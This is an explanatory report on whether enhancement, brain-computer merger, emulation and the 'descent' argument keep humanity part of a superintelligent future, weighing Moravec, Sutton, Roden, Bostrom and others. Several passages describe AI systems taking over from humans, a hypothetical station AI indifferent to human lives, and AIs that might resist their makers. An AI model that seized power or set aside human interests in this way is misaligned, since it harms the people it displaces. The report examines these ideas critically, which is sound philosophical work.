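# Whether human enhancement and brain-computer merger would keep humans part of a superintelligent future

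## What enhancement and merger mean, and the four questions in dispute

Human enhancement means raising a person's abilities beyond the healthy range by genetic, medical or electronic means. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Both come up in arguments about superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field. If people build one, it may end up with most of the power and resources that humans hold now. Some engineers and technology executives think the future could still be a human one, because people could enhance themselves or merge with machines, and even if they didn't, the machines would be human creations. Critics reply that the resulting beings could have goals alien to present humans, and that a merged being could be only a very small part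 human.

The two sides often talk past each other, because "enhancement", "merger" and "human" each cover several different things.

### What the words cover

Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, count an intervention as enhancement if it improves a person's functioning beyond the normal or adds a capability that normal people lack. Treatment that only restores health does not qualify. The distinction is not always clear. A paralysed person who moves a cursor by thought regains an ordinary ability, but by a means that no healthy person has, and Erler and Müller call such cases "therapeutic enhancements". Engineers design brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) mainly for patients, so most of what we know about living with an implant comes from people who wanted to regain a lost ability, and very little comes from healthy people hoping to keep pace with a computer.

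Erler and Müller also describe a common distinction between enhancements and tools. On this view, a calculator is a tool because it gives its user the right answer without improving the user's own arithmetic. A chatbot that drafts someone's letters is also a tool, however useful it is.

"Merger" is an even looser term. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, allowed that a merge might mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay on AI and government, treats the merge as a spectrum, suggests that wearable devices may be enough, and finds early traces of it in earphones that filter street noise. At the far end, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) draws on science fiction for mergers in which several people fuse into one. Altman's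 claim that the merge has already started is easy to defend if phones and social media feeds count, as they did for him, but it doesn't support the stronger versions. This report uses "hybrid" for the strict sense of merger, a single working mind made of a living human brain and machine parts.

Erler and Müller quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, which requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". A program that beats everyone only at chess does not meet it. Bostrom deliberately left open how a superintelligence would be built. A computer program could qualify, but so in principle could a human-computer hybrid, which is why some people see merging as a way for humans to remain part of a superintelligent future.

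### Five cases, ordered by how much of a present human remains

Of all enhanced people, those with edited or selected genes remain the most like humans today. Parents or doctors choose among embryos or change some DNA, and the resulting person has a human body, a human brain and a childhood. But embryo selection produces new people, as ordinary reproduction does, so it doesn't enhance anyone already alive.

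A person with a brain implant is a living adult with an extra channel to a computer. An implanted brain-computer interface (BCI) uses fine electrodes beside neurons to pick up their electrical pulses, and software translates the pulses into commands, such as moving a cursor. Other BCIs don't require surgery, but they read weaker signals from outside the skull and capture less detail. Two-way devices also send current into the brain. If a surgeon removes a read-only implant, the patient loses a way to control a machine but keeps the rest of their mind.

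In a hybrid, the machine parts do some of the thinking, so removing them would take away some of the person's memory, reasoning or wants. No sharp line separates a hybrid from a person with an implant. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a gradual path in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). It would start by connecting new devices through millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the nerve bundle that joins the two halves of the brain. More attachments would follow until people had found ways to replace every part. Minsky wrote that "we'll be making ourselves into machines." Well before that point, the machinery could far outgrow the brain, since engineers can keep adding to it while the brain stays the same size.

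An emulation, also called an upload, has no living tissue. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the basic idea as scanning a particular brain in detail, then building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Imitating someone's behaviour is not enough. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate this with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, whereas a true emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

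Nobody is close to emulating a human. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. Researchers also do not know which biological details a faithful copy would need. To map a brain, laboratories fix it chemically after death and cut it into ultrathin slices, so with methods of this kind the original person would be dead before the copy ran.

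A designed AI is one that people build from scratch, without using a human brain as a part or a template. The most familiar kind is the language model. Developers train it to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors, and then reward the kinds of answers they prefer.

This ordering is based on what comes from a living person, not on resemblance to one. A designed AI trained on human writing might sound more like a present-day human than an emulation would after spending subjective centuries rewriting itself.

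This ordering is also roughly the reverse of the roboticist Hans Moravec's ranking by capability. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) argued that a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", because protein survives only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and neurons switch fewer than a thousand times per second, against billions for computer components. He thought that putting a human brain in a robot body would not help much, since the brain's limits would remain, and that the only full solution was to get the mind out of the brain. His argument is about components, and switching speed alone does not determine how well a mind works. If he was even roughly right, however, the people who keep the most of their humanity also have the least room to become more capable.

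### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A successor is a being that replaces present humans as the main holder of power and resources. Any of the five cases might in principle produce one. People who ask whether such a future would still be "ours" may mean any of four things.

Membership is the question of whether these beings would count as part of humanity. The descent argument holds that they would, because beings made by people are humanity's offspring. Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, called intelligent machines children of our minds and wrote that they will "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values". That they will share our goals is a prediction, which could turn out false even if they do grow from us.

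The survival question is whether the person who merges would still exist afterwards. Humanity could carry on through its descendants even after everyone now alive had died, so answering yes to the membership question doesn't settle this one. Moravec wanted more than descendants. He asked whether "you and I, personally" could take part, and imagined a robot surgeon who replaces a conscious patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer. The patient tests each simulated layer with a push-button before the surgeon removes the tissue, and never loses the train of thought. But Moravec expected transferred minds to trade skills and memories until each one remembered mostly other people's experiences, at which point, he wrote, ideas of life, death and identity would lose their present meaning. A person might therefore survive the operation and then gradually lose their identity. Similarly, if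 two people's minds fuse into one, it is unclear whether both have survived, or either.

Another question is whether what people care about would survive enhancement or merger. Value drift is gradual change in what a person, lineage or society cares about, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. Moravec supposed that someone whose mind ran a thousand times faster would want to delay boredom to have patience for long problems. That change would be sensible and freely chosen, but a long series of such changes could still produce a mind that the original person would not have recognised or liked. A designed AI has no earlier person to drift away from, and the corresponding problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves want or value.

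Another question is whether humans would still influence what happens. According to the keep-up argument, humans can stay influential beside superintelligence by merging with machines. *Humanity's Next Leap* says that augmenting the brain is probably the only way for people to keep up with the invention and complexity that AI will bring. It also concedes that nobody knows whether any of these technologies will let humans keep pace.

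The four questions can have different answers in the same case. Suppose a company scans a schoolteacher's brain after her death and runs an emulation so faithful that her friends notice no difference. The emulation loves the same people and supports the same causes, so the teacher's values have carried on. Whether she has survived is open to argument, since her brain is gone. Her friends may well go on treating her as human. But the emulation has no say in anything, because the company owns the computer and can pause it or cut its connection to the outside world, it has no vote or property, and superintelligent systems elsewhere give better advice on every subject. It is just as conceivable that a hybrid would have enormous power but no longer want anything its human member once wanted.

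In some public disagreements, the two sides are addressing different questions. Altman wrote in 2017 that humans would be the first species to "design our own descendants". The Nation (2026) read the same post as a sign that he did not expect humanity to exist in its current form for long. These descriptions are compatible, because "descendants" suggests a yes to the membership question, while the magazine objects to the loss of humans as they are now.

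### From "mind children" to merger companies

Moravec popularised the image of machines as offspring in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Minsky took it up in 1994, when he asked whether robots would inherit the earth and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." In 1999 Moravec predicted that machines would reach human levels of intelligence by 2040 and surpass them by 2050. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave brain emulation a technical programme. Elon Musk founded Neuralink, a maker of brain implants, in 2016. According to *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive one of its devices on 28 January 2024. In January 2026 OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* announced that the company was backing a laboratory, co-founded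 by Altman in a personal capacity, with the long-term mission of "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*, citing Bloomberg, put the whole funding round at $252 million. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported in September that the futurist was joining Subsense, whose planned interface involves snorting nanoparticles and would need no surgery. The companies' immediate aim of connecting brains to machines better is more modest than Moravec's aim of taking the mind out of the brain.

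### Which evidence bears on which question

Membership is a philosophical question that no measurement can settle, because it depends on what "humanity" means and why belonging to it should matter. Surveys can show which beings the public would accept as human, and public acceptance could decide who gets rights, but the majority can be wrong about who is human.

The debate about survival also relies mostly on argument, much of it about imagined operations like Moravec's. Implant users can say whether they still feel like themselves. Their testimony is useful, but they have a small device and an intact brain, which is very different from having a mind that is mostly machine. The report by Zanichelli and colleagues covers emulation in technical detail but leaves out consciousness and the preservation of personality.

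Values are easier to observe. Researchers can ask AI systems and people the same questions and compare the answers, and they can ask implant users whether what they want has changed. They can also model competition to see which kinds of successor would spread under given assumptions, though the results are only as reliable as those assumptions.

Influence is the easiest of the four to measure. Engineers can measure an interface's information transfer rate, which is how many bits of intended information pass through it per second. Geneticists can estimate how much ability embryo selection would add. Experiments on people working with AI systems can show whether the human improves or worsens the result. All of this concerns present devices and present AI, so extending it to a world with superintelligence requires some kind of model.

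That model should also include the brain's own limits. Minsky cited a review of memory experiments by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, in which people never learned and retained more than about two bits per second for any extended period. Minsky admitted that the experiments did not much resemble real life. But if the figure is anywhere near right, a faster connection to a computer would not by itself make anyone learn faster.

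## Whether being built by people makes an AI system part of humanity

A designed AI has no biological tie to people, so anyone who wants to count it as part of humanity needs another reason. The usual one is that people built it, which makes it humanity's child. Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky made this argument in the 1980s and 1990s. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), made the same argument in September 2025.

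### The descent argument in steps

None of the three wrote the argument out formally. Put together from what they wrote and said, it runs roughly like this:

1. Humanity is a lineage of culture as well as of genes.
2. Intelligent machines will grow out of that culture, because people will design and teach them.
3. Minds that grow out of a lineage in this way are its offspring.
4. A lineage's offspring belong to it.
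5. So intelligent machines will belong to humanity.
6. Parents should help their offspring and eventually make way for them.
7. So humanity loses nothing essential if intelligent machines take over.

Moravec supplied most of the argument for counting AI systems as part of humanity. In his 1989 account, biological evolution produced brains that could learn, language turned learning into culture, and culture now changes far faster than genes do. Machines as capable as people would let culture continue without biology. His book *Mind Children* called present-day people "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture", a line quoted in *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's 1989 New Yorker review. If culture is the half that matters, a machine that continues it has inherited the important part. Moravec also expected machines to inherit human goals. He told Charles Platt, for the 1995 Wired profile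 *Superhumanism*, that robots would learn everything they knew from people and that their goals would be "imitations of ours".

Moravec openly acknowledged that machines might replace humans. *Mind Children* describes the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's* *Mind Children*). In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he conceded that the machines could quickly "displace us from existence". This alarmed him less than it did other people because he considered the machines our progeny and "ourselves in more potent form". He thought humanity should give them every advantage and bow out when it had nothing left to contribute. Without the claim of kinship, the synopsis gives little reason to welcome a species building its own replacement.

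Minsky said less about humans giving way to machines. He thought it made little sense to divide the future into "us" and "them", and he preferred Moravec's talk of mind-children. But he also asked what these children should know, how many of them people should make, and who should decide their attributes. He ended his essay by saying that people owe their minds to all the creatures that ever struggled through evolution, and that the job now is to make sure this work does not end in "meaningless waste". A machine civilisation could be humanity's child in Minsky's sense and still produce the waste he feared, for example by using the galaxy's resources for something pointless.

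In his 1994 talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec was less definite about robots' kinship with humanity. He said that humanity would have either produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. He expected voters to keep even very superior robots in "disenfranchised bondage" on Earth, and he had few qualms about this because engineers could build a robot to enjoy serving. A person who wanted to become a robot without limits would first have to renounce legal standing as a human being, including the vote and the right to live on Earth. So Moravec either did not think humanity's offspring fully belonged to it or did not think belonging gave them many rights.

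### Sutton's four steps, and his separate claim about kinship

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, asked Sutton about succession to AI. Sutton replied that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" was inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single agreed view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
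3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, but two are open to question. A lack of consensus today does not show that governments could never agree to restrict one technology, and among humans the cleverest people do not hold most of the power. Even if Sutton is right that superintelligent beings will end up in charge, his argument does not depend on who made those beings. If a superintelligent probe arrived from another star next year, the same reasoning would imply that it would gain resources and power, yet nobody would call it humanity's child. A household robot that had learned everything from one family, on the other hand, might have a fair claim to be their offspring even if it had no power.

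Some people expect superintelligence to take over from humans but don't see it as humanity's child. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an AI builder at one of the big laboratories who expected superintelligence to leave people permanently without power and could see no other option for humanity. The builder said this was not his preferred outcome, only a better one than everybody dying.

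Later in the interview, Sutton said that whether to consider AIs part of humanity or something different is "our choice." People could call AIs their offspring and celebrate the AIs' achievements, or they could say "they're not us" and be horrified. He acknowledged that calling this a choice seems odd, given how strongly people hold their answers.

Some kinds of membership do depend on choice. A couple can make a boy part of their family by deciding to adopt him, though this does not settle whether he will be kind to his sisters. If membership in humanity works like adoption, descent no longer matters. If someone then declines to count AIs as family, Moravec cannot show that this is a mistake by pointing out that people built them.

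Sutton argued for choosing pride because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building intelligence would be a great success in that effort. He also asked Patel to take "the point of view of the universe". Plants, animals and people are replicators, he said, and parents can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works. Designed minds would be different because their makers could understand them and change them on purpose. Sutton ranked this transition with the formation of stars and the beginning of life. If the change is that large, however, it counts against a family resemblance between people and AI, because every human who has ever lived is a replicator. Sutton's view of the transition also fits poorly with his remark from the same month, in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based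 on fear*, that people should not think of AI as "a new and alien thing".

In *The future of AI*, the abstract for a February 2026 talk, Sutton wrote that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage and pride. But people do not have to embrace whatever they cannot prevent. A patient may accept an incurable illness, and face it bravely, without being proud of it. Sutton's argument also needs the claim that the successors would be good, and he said in the interview with Patel that succession could turn out well or badly.

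### Being human does not entitle anyone to power

Patel did not dispute that AIs are part of humanity, but he told Sutton that this is no reason to feel comfortable, because the Nazis were human too. He argued that anyone who learned the next generation would be Nazis would hesitate to hand them power.

Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or governments, and that how people feel about change depends on how good they think the present is. He thinks it is "pretty bad". Patel answered that someone in early 1900s Russia who thought the tsar was governing badly would still have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it. Sutton then warned people against feeling entitled because they were here first. He thought people should mostly work towards local goals, since rival plans for the whole future lead to conflict.

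Patel's argument about membership is stronger. Most people have no say over nuclear weapons, but the leaders who do still breathe the same air and need other people to grow their food. An AI that needed neither would be under much less pressure to keep everyone else alive. Sutton's worry about conflict is harder to dismiss, because somebody would have to choose the AI's values. Patel suggested acting as decent parents do. They don't plan for a son to become president, but they try to raise him so that he would behave well if he did. When Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, Patel said he didn't think so, but that parents teach honesty and a refusal to do harm anyway.

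Sutton granted that teaching children general principles makes sense, and he added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. The second point is a significant concession, because a voluntary succession is one people can refuse, and his four steps describe a process that nobody can stop.

Human origin also seems too weak a basis for counting something as part of humanity. People made hydrogen bombs, and nobody thinks humanity would live on in them. Moravec could reply that bombs have no minds and learned nothing from anyone, whereas his robots would be "built in our image and likeness". That is reasonable, but it relies on likeness rather than origin, and a designer who intends to produce likeness may not succeed. The same problem arises with dogs, which people bred from wolves over thousands of years, partly for their temperament. Dogs have minds, live in our homes and learn from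 us, and most owners would call them family, but few would consider them part of humanity.

### Roden: descended from humanity, but no longer part of it

The philosopher David Roden (2011) offers a way to accept that AI systems descend from humans while denying that they are part of humanity. He begins by distinguishing narrow descent from wide descent. Narrow descendants of humans come from sexual reproduction. Wide descendants can come from humans by any route, including a purely technical one, so they include AIs, synthetic life-forms and uploaded minds as well as biological children.

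He traces these wide descendants to a composite system he calls the Wide Human, which consists of people and the technology and culture they live by. A power station, a dairy herd and a spreadsheet program all belong to it because they serve goals that people set, though none of them is a human being. A chatbot that answers a company's email belongs to the Wide Human in the same way.

In his 2014 book *Posthuman Life*, Roden added the disconnection thesis, which defines when something has left the Wide Human. A being is posthuman if it or its wide human ancestors originated inside the Wide Human and it now acts outside it. It must be able to acquire purposes that humans did not set, and this independence must result from some technological change in its powers. Roden calls such beings feral. A feral cat descends from house cats but finds its own food. Because the thesis depends on a break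 in the being's relationship with the Wide Human, Roden does not need to find a human essence that the posthuman lacks.

If Roden is right, the descent argument rests on a false premise, that a lineage's offspring belong to it. The argument also fails for the successor machines it was meant to cover. An AI that held most of the world's power and set its own purposes would be outside the human system. An obedient AI would stay inside it, but would not be a successor, because people would still hold the power.

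Ordinary children also acquire purposes their parents did not set, and some emigrate, but they still depend on human languages, tools and institutions. No change in their technical powers has freed them from these. The thesis is less clear about an AI that sets its own goals but trades with people every day and relies on their factories. Disconnection probably comes in degrees, and on Roden's account a disconnected being is hard to predict but not necessarily bad. One reviewer, whom Routledge quotes on its page for the book, takes Roden to challenge the idea that future moral agents descended from humanity would be agents of a kind we recognise. Their moral outlook might be one we cannot imagine.

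### Four kinds of descent, tested on one machine

"Descended from us" can mean at least four things, and whether a machine qualifies can depend on which is meant. Moravec described to Platt a company that sets up an automated research division in space and then goes out of business, leaving what he called "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Suppose the builders of the AI running such a station first trained it on most of what people have written, then rewarded it for discovering new materials. The company went bankrupt forty years ago, and nobody has given the AI an instruction since.

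*Causation.* The station's AI exists because people built it. This is the easiest kind of descent to prove, but it is the weakest evidence that the AI is part of humanity, since people also made the plastic in the oceans, which is not part of humanity.

The AI starts with a great deal of human culture. It keeps its logs in English, uses human mathematics and can recite *Hamlet*. After forty years of redesigning itself, it may use its own notation for both the logs and the mathematics, and it has no reason to keep *Hamlet* if it needs the storage.

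How much culture a machine inherits also depends on how people train it, and Sutton's technical views weaken his description of AIs as offspring. He told Patel that methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly been outperformed by methods that learn from experience and computation. They discussed two superhuman Go programs, AlphaGo and the stronger AlphaZero, and Sutton attributed AlphaZero's improvement to learning from experience without human knowledge. If this pattern holds generally, the machines that take over will be those with the least human culture. Sutton does think people could pass on values through upbringing. In an interview that IBM published in Japanese, he compared AIs to children who learn fairness and compassion when adults show these qualities, and he warned that treating AIs as adversaries could produce systems that resist. Such an upbringing would pass on real culture,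 but it would require adults who stay around and AIs that learn from their example as human children do.

*Values.* The station's AI has the goal of finding new materials. It could write a moving letter of condolence, because it has read thousands of them, but it would divert power to save a stranded crew only if the rescue helped its research. So it knows a great deal about what people care about, but it has not inherited those values. Researchers can test today's AI systems for shared values directly, so they don't need to infer them from ancestry.

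*Experience.* The AI was never a child, and it has never been hungry or lost a friend. An emulation of a dead miner would share much more of human experience, since it would remember her childhood even though it ran on the same hardware. A designed AI might come to share some human experience by living among people for years, but the station's AI has spent most of its existence alone.

The machine is clearly our descendant in the sense that people caused it to exist, but its culture is less and less ours, and it shares hardly any of our values or experience. Moravec's reassurance depended on the machine inheriting our values, and the fact that people built it doesn't show that it did.

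### Whether the values would survive

Moravec expected values to change. In his 1994 talk, he described machines and former humans in space redesigning themselves again and again. The laws that people had built into company robots would matter less and less without human voters to maintain them. Each being would keep a core of rarely changed principles, which he called a constitution. Over time, the constitutions that helped their owners survive would become more common, with Darwinian selection as "the final arbiter". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines are our children because they share our goals, since they would keep those goals only as long as the goals helped them survive.

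Moravec expected superintelligent beings to benefit from behaving decently, because they could remember dealings with billions of others and cheats would find few partners. But a good reputation is mainly useful with those who have something to trade, and in the same talk he expected that a being who fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten. He thought this might routinely happen to humans who stayed on Earth too long before converting themselves.

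Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that human values have many parts, and that a mind that inherited nearly all of them could still produce a worthless future if one important part were missing. His best-known example is boredom. A mind that had every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Delaying boredom was also one of the first changes that Moravec expected an uploaded person to make. Some delay may be safe, but Yudkowsky's example gives a reason to be careful with that change.

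The economist Robin Hanson replies that our biological descendants would also grow different from us. A Roman senator would have been appalled by a society without slaves in which women vote, and most people today are glad that he could not make his values permanent. Perhaps we are in the senator's position. If people accept large changes in their great-great-grandchildren, they need a reason to reject the same changes in machines.

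The senator and a modern Roman have nearly the same brain, both had a childhood, and both would probably run into a burning house for their children. Human values have changed a lot, but within limits set by human biology. A designed AI need not start or stay within those limits, which is a reason, though not a decisive one, to distinguish it from our biological descendants. Hanson's comparison can also make people more worried about those descendants instead of less worried about machines. Patel told Sutton that there are possible future humans we would be "quite concerned about".

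Much of this disagreement depends on whether good values require the details of human psychology. If any sufficiently intelligent mind would come to care about the happiness of others, it hardly matters that the station's AI began with none of our attachments. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence does not lead a mind to care in this way, while people who want AI to inherit the world often think it does. In a definition quoted in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes them as believing that AIs could become our moral superiors. That belief doesn't depend on people having built the AI, since a morally superior mind from another star would have an equally good claim to inherit the world.

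### The charge of speciesism

Other defenders of succession skip the question of kinship and accuse their critics of prejudice. Speciesism, a word modelled on "racism", means giving a being less moral weight merely because it belongs to another species. Elon Musk says that the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a speciesist for putting humanity ahead of digital forms of life. Moravec had similarly written in 1989 that only "human chauvinists" would see any advantage in a genetically engineered superhuman over other robots.

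The philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference for humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice" and argued that it is unlike racism. Racists who have to justify themselves usually invent false claims about the people they despise, whereas people openly give and accept "she's a human being" as a reason for helping a stranger. Williams also denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which humans could matter more or less than something else. He held that people value things from their own point of view. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and he thought a human could reasonably refuse to help them and ask which side the other humans were on. Sutton appeals to the point of view of the universe, which is the sort of argument Williams rejected.

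Critics of Williams answer that racists also appeal to loyalty, so a preference isn't innocent just because it comes from loyalty. This seems right. If an AI could suffer, its pain would not matter less because its mind ran on chips. Whether any AI can suffer is a separate, open question. Minsky thought that every philosophical proof that machines cannot feel assumes what it sets out to prove, and Moravec asked how anyone could show that a robot that seems conscious, and claims to be, isn't.

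But even someone who gives a conscious AI equal moral weight does not have to make way for it. I can think my neighbour's children matter as much as mine and still object if they take my house. Page's charge has force against people who would torture a feeling machine for fun, but little against people who don't want a machine to kill or rule them.

The charge also fits badly with the descent argument. If it is wrong to favour beings because they are our kin, AIs being our children gives us no reason to favour them. If kinship does justify special concern, existing humans have at least as strong a claim to it.

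### Whether humanity would be extinct

When Platt suggested that the machines would bring about humanity's demise, Moravec disagreed. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. Yet in the same interview he said he did not expect humanity to last long once machines in space took an interest in the Earth. He was using two senses of extinction, and writers on the subject use at least three.

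On the biological definition, humanity is extinct when the last member of our species dies, whatever comes afterwards. Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's visions of the future, uses this definition. Torres complains that the label "AI successionism" covers only people who want a separate AI to inherit the world, and leaves out the many who reject that idea but still want posthumans to replace our species. This second group wants the posthumans to be "extensions of us", for example uploads of their own minds. Torres calls both outlooks pro-extinctionist because the biological species dies out in either case.

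If humanity is defined by descent, it is extinct only if it leaves no successors, and machines count as successors. Moravec denied that there would be an extinction in this sense. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk is broader still, since it refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include an intelligent species descended from raccoons.

In his review of *Mind Children*, Leithauser suggested something stricter than either. He thought that mortality shapes human life so thoroughly that an immortal human might not be human at all, and that people might therefore make humanity extinct by making themselves immortal.

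| Is humanity extinct if... | AI systems remain after the last person dies? | everyone becomes an upload? | people stay biological but stop dying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction means the end of the biological species | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extinction means leaving no successors, machines included | No | No | No |
| Extinction means the end of mortal human life, as Leithauser suggested | Yes | Yes | Yes |

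Someone who worries mainly about values would instead test whether anything still cares about what people cared about. The station's AI would fail that test even though it meets Moravec's definition.

Moravec's comparison with children also leaves out how the older generation dies. Parents die of age or illness, usually after years of help from their children, who do not cause their deaths. Moravec expected a machine takeover to be "swift and painless". If it killed everyone, each person would lose the rest of their life, and calling the machines their descendants would not make that loss any smaller.

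## Whether enhanced people and hybrids remain human and remain themselves

Unlike a designed AI, an enhanced person starts out human. She has human parents and a childhood, and nobody thinks a patient stops being human when a surgeon puts electrodes in her head. But after enough changes, she might stop being human, or stop being the person who agreed to the first operation. Apart from patients' reports of feeling changed by current implants, nearly all the evidence on these two risks comes from thought experiments, because nobody has yet altered a person enough to find out.

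### Whether radical enhancement takes people out of humanity

Nicholas Agar, an ethicist in New Zealand, opposes radical enhancement but not all enhancement. According to Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, an earlier book by Agar defended parents who enhance their future children, provided that the changes enrich a child's life plans and do not constrain them. In *Humanity's End*, Agar (2010) argues that the value of an experience depends on the species of the one having it, so humans have a strong reason to remain human. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar opposes improvements that greatly exceed what people can do now.

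If Agar is right, a person deciding whether to be enhanced has good reason to keep the pleasures she already has, even if enhancement might bring splendid new ones, because the new ones would suit a different kind of being. Suppose a woman has played second violin with the same three friends every Thursday for thirty years. An enhancement would let her hold every quartet ever written in her head at once, but the music she plays with her friends would then be too simple to interest her.

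Children also give up the pleasures of the sandpit as they grow up, and nobody tries to prevent it. Agar could answer that a child grows into a life that adults already lead and can describe to her, whereas nobody can tell the violinist what her life will be like after enhancement. Slow change is a bigger problem for him. If each generation is only modestly more enhanced than the one before, nobody takes a radical step, yet the twentieth generation may be as bored by quartets as the enhanced violinist.

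Other critics think enhancement would degrade people. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, quotes the bioethicist Leon Kass, who wrote that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him and that trying to turn him into more than a man might too. Kass expected people who mastered their own nature to end up like the contented citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom replied that Huxley's citizens are less capable than we are because their rulers deliberately stunted most of them. He added that human nature includes dementia, torture and racism, so something is not worth keeping just because it is natural.

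Francis Fukuyama fears the political effects of enhancement. In the passages that Bostrom quotes, Fukuyama holds that something unique about the human race, which he calls "Factor X", gives every member a higher moral status than the rest of nature. On Bostrom's reading, Fukuyama worries that new kinds of enhanced people would cause others, such as infants, disabled people or the unenhanced, to lose some of their current moral status, and that the equal dignity on which liberal democracy depends would then collapse.

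Bostrom answered that dignity can mean either moral status, which is the right to a basic level of respect, or excellence of character. He saw no reason why posthumans could not have both. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without taking it from anyone who already had it. He also wrote that dignity consists in what we are and could become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin". So one of the best-known defenders of posthumans does not rely on the descent argument. If he is right, a hybrid could deserve full respect whether or not it still counted as human.

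But the history he cites may be a poor guide to enhancement. When men gave women the vote, men were the stronger party, and they stayed inside the circle. Radically enhanced people would be stronger than the people who admitted them, and could later decide whether to keep the unenhanced in it.

### What happens to people who stay unenhanced

George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predicted in 2002 that a posthuman species would probably see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first. They wanted the world to treat inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity. Agar also warns that posthumans could tyrannize humans.

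Bostrom thought this unlikely. The laws of modern societies already work even though people differ greatly in strength and talent. He expected enhanced and unenhanced people to overlap along a continuum rather than split cleanly into two species. He observed that the tallest ninety per cent of the population do not gang up and kill the shortest tenth, though in principle they could.

This argument is convincing for modest enhancements but less so for radical ones. Height gives almost nobody power over the police, and tall people still depend on short people for work such as driving buses and delivering babies. Radically enhanced people might not face either limit. Bostrom considered a being capable of taking over the planet, and he said its creator would have an obligation to make sure it had humane inclinations. That obligation does little to protect everybody else if the creator fails to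 meet it.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that moral status has a threshold. Anyone who can understand and respond to reasons is fully a person, and someone who does this better is not more of a person. If he is right, the existence of more intelligent people cannot lower unenhanced people's moral status. It could still lower their wages and leave others with little reason to respect their rights.

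None of these writers shows that an enhanced person would stop being human. In the biological sense, she remains human as long as she is a living human organism, even if machines do most of her thinking. On Roden's account, she would leave the Wide Human only by setting her own purposes outside it. An enhanced surgeon who works in a hospital and pays taxes has not done that. Agar's argument is about whether the change would be wise for her, and it applies even if everyone still calls her human.

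### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The survival question is easiest to study in a case where nothing about the person's abilities changes. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a 2010 paper, describes a procedure like the one Moravec imagined, but on the scale of single cells:

1. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron and learns how the neuron responds to signals from its neighbours.
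2. Once the device can simulate the neuron well enough, it takes the neuron's place. It may do the processing itself or send it by radio to a computer.
3. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they behave as before.
4. Devices repeat this for every other neuron until none is left.

The procedure assumes that a computer can reproduce everything a neuron does that matters to the rest of the brain. Chalmers concedes that this is a substantive claim, and that a computer copy would be impossible if some part of the process could not be computed. Other cells and chemicals may matter too. Minsky thought engineers could ignore most of the detail, because each system in a living body has evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens inside the smaller systems it depends on. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a person's memories.

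It also assumes that consciousness depends on how the parts work together, not on what they are made of. Chalmers defends this by asking what would happen to the patient's experience as her parts were replaced. If it vanished suddenly when one part was replaced, a surgeon could swap that part in ten smaller pieces, then swap the critical piece in ten smaller ones, until her whole conscious life depended on one speck of tissue. If it faded gradually, she might see in black and white while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that her consciousness would probably stay intact.

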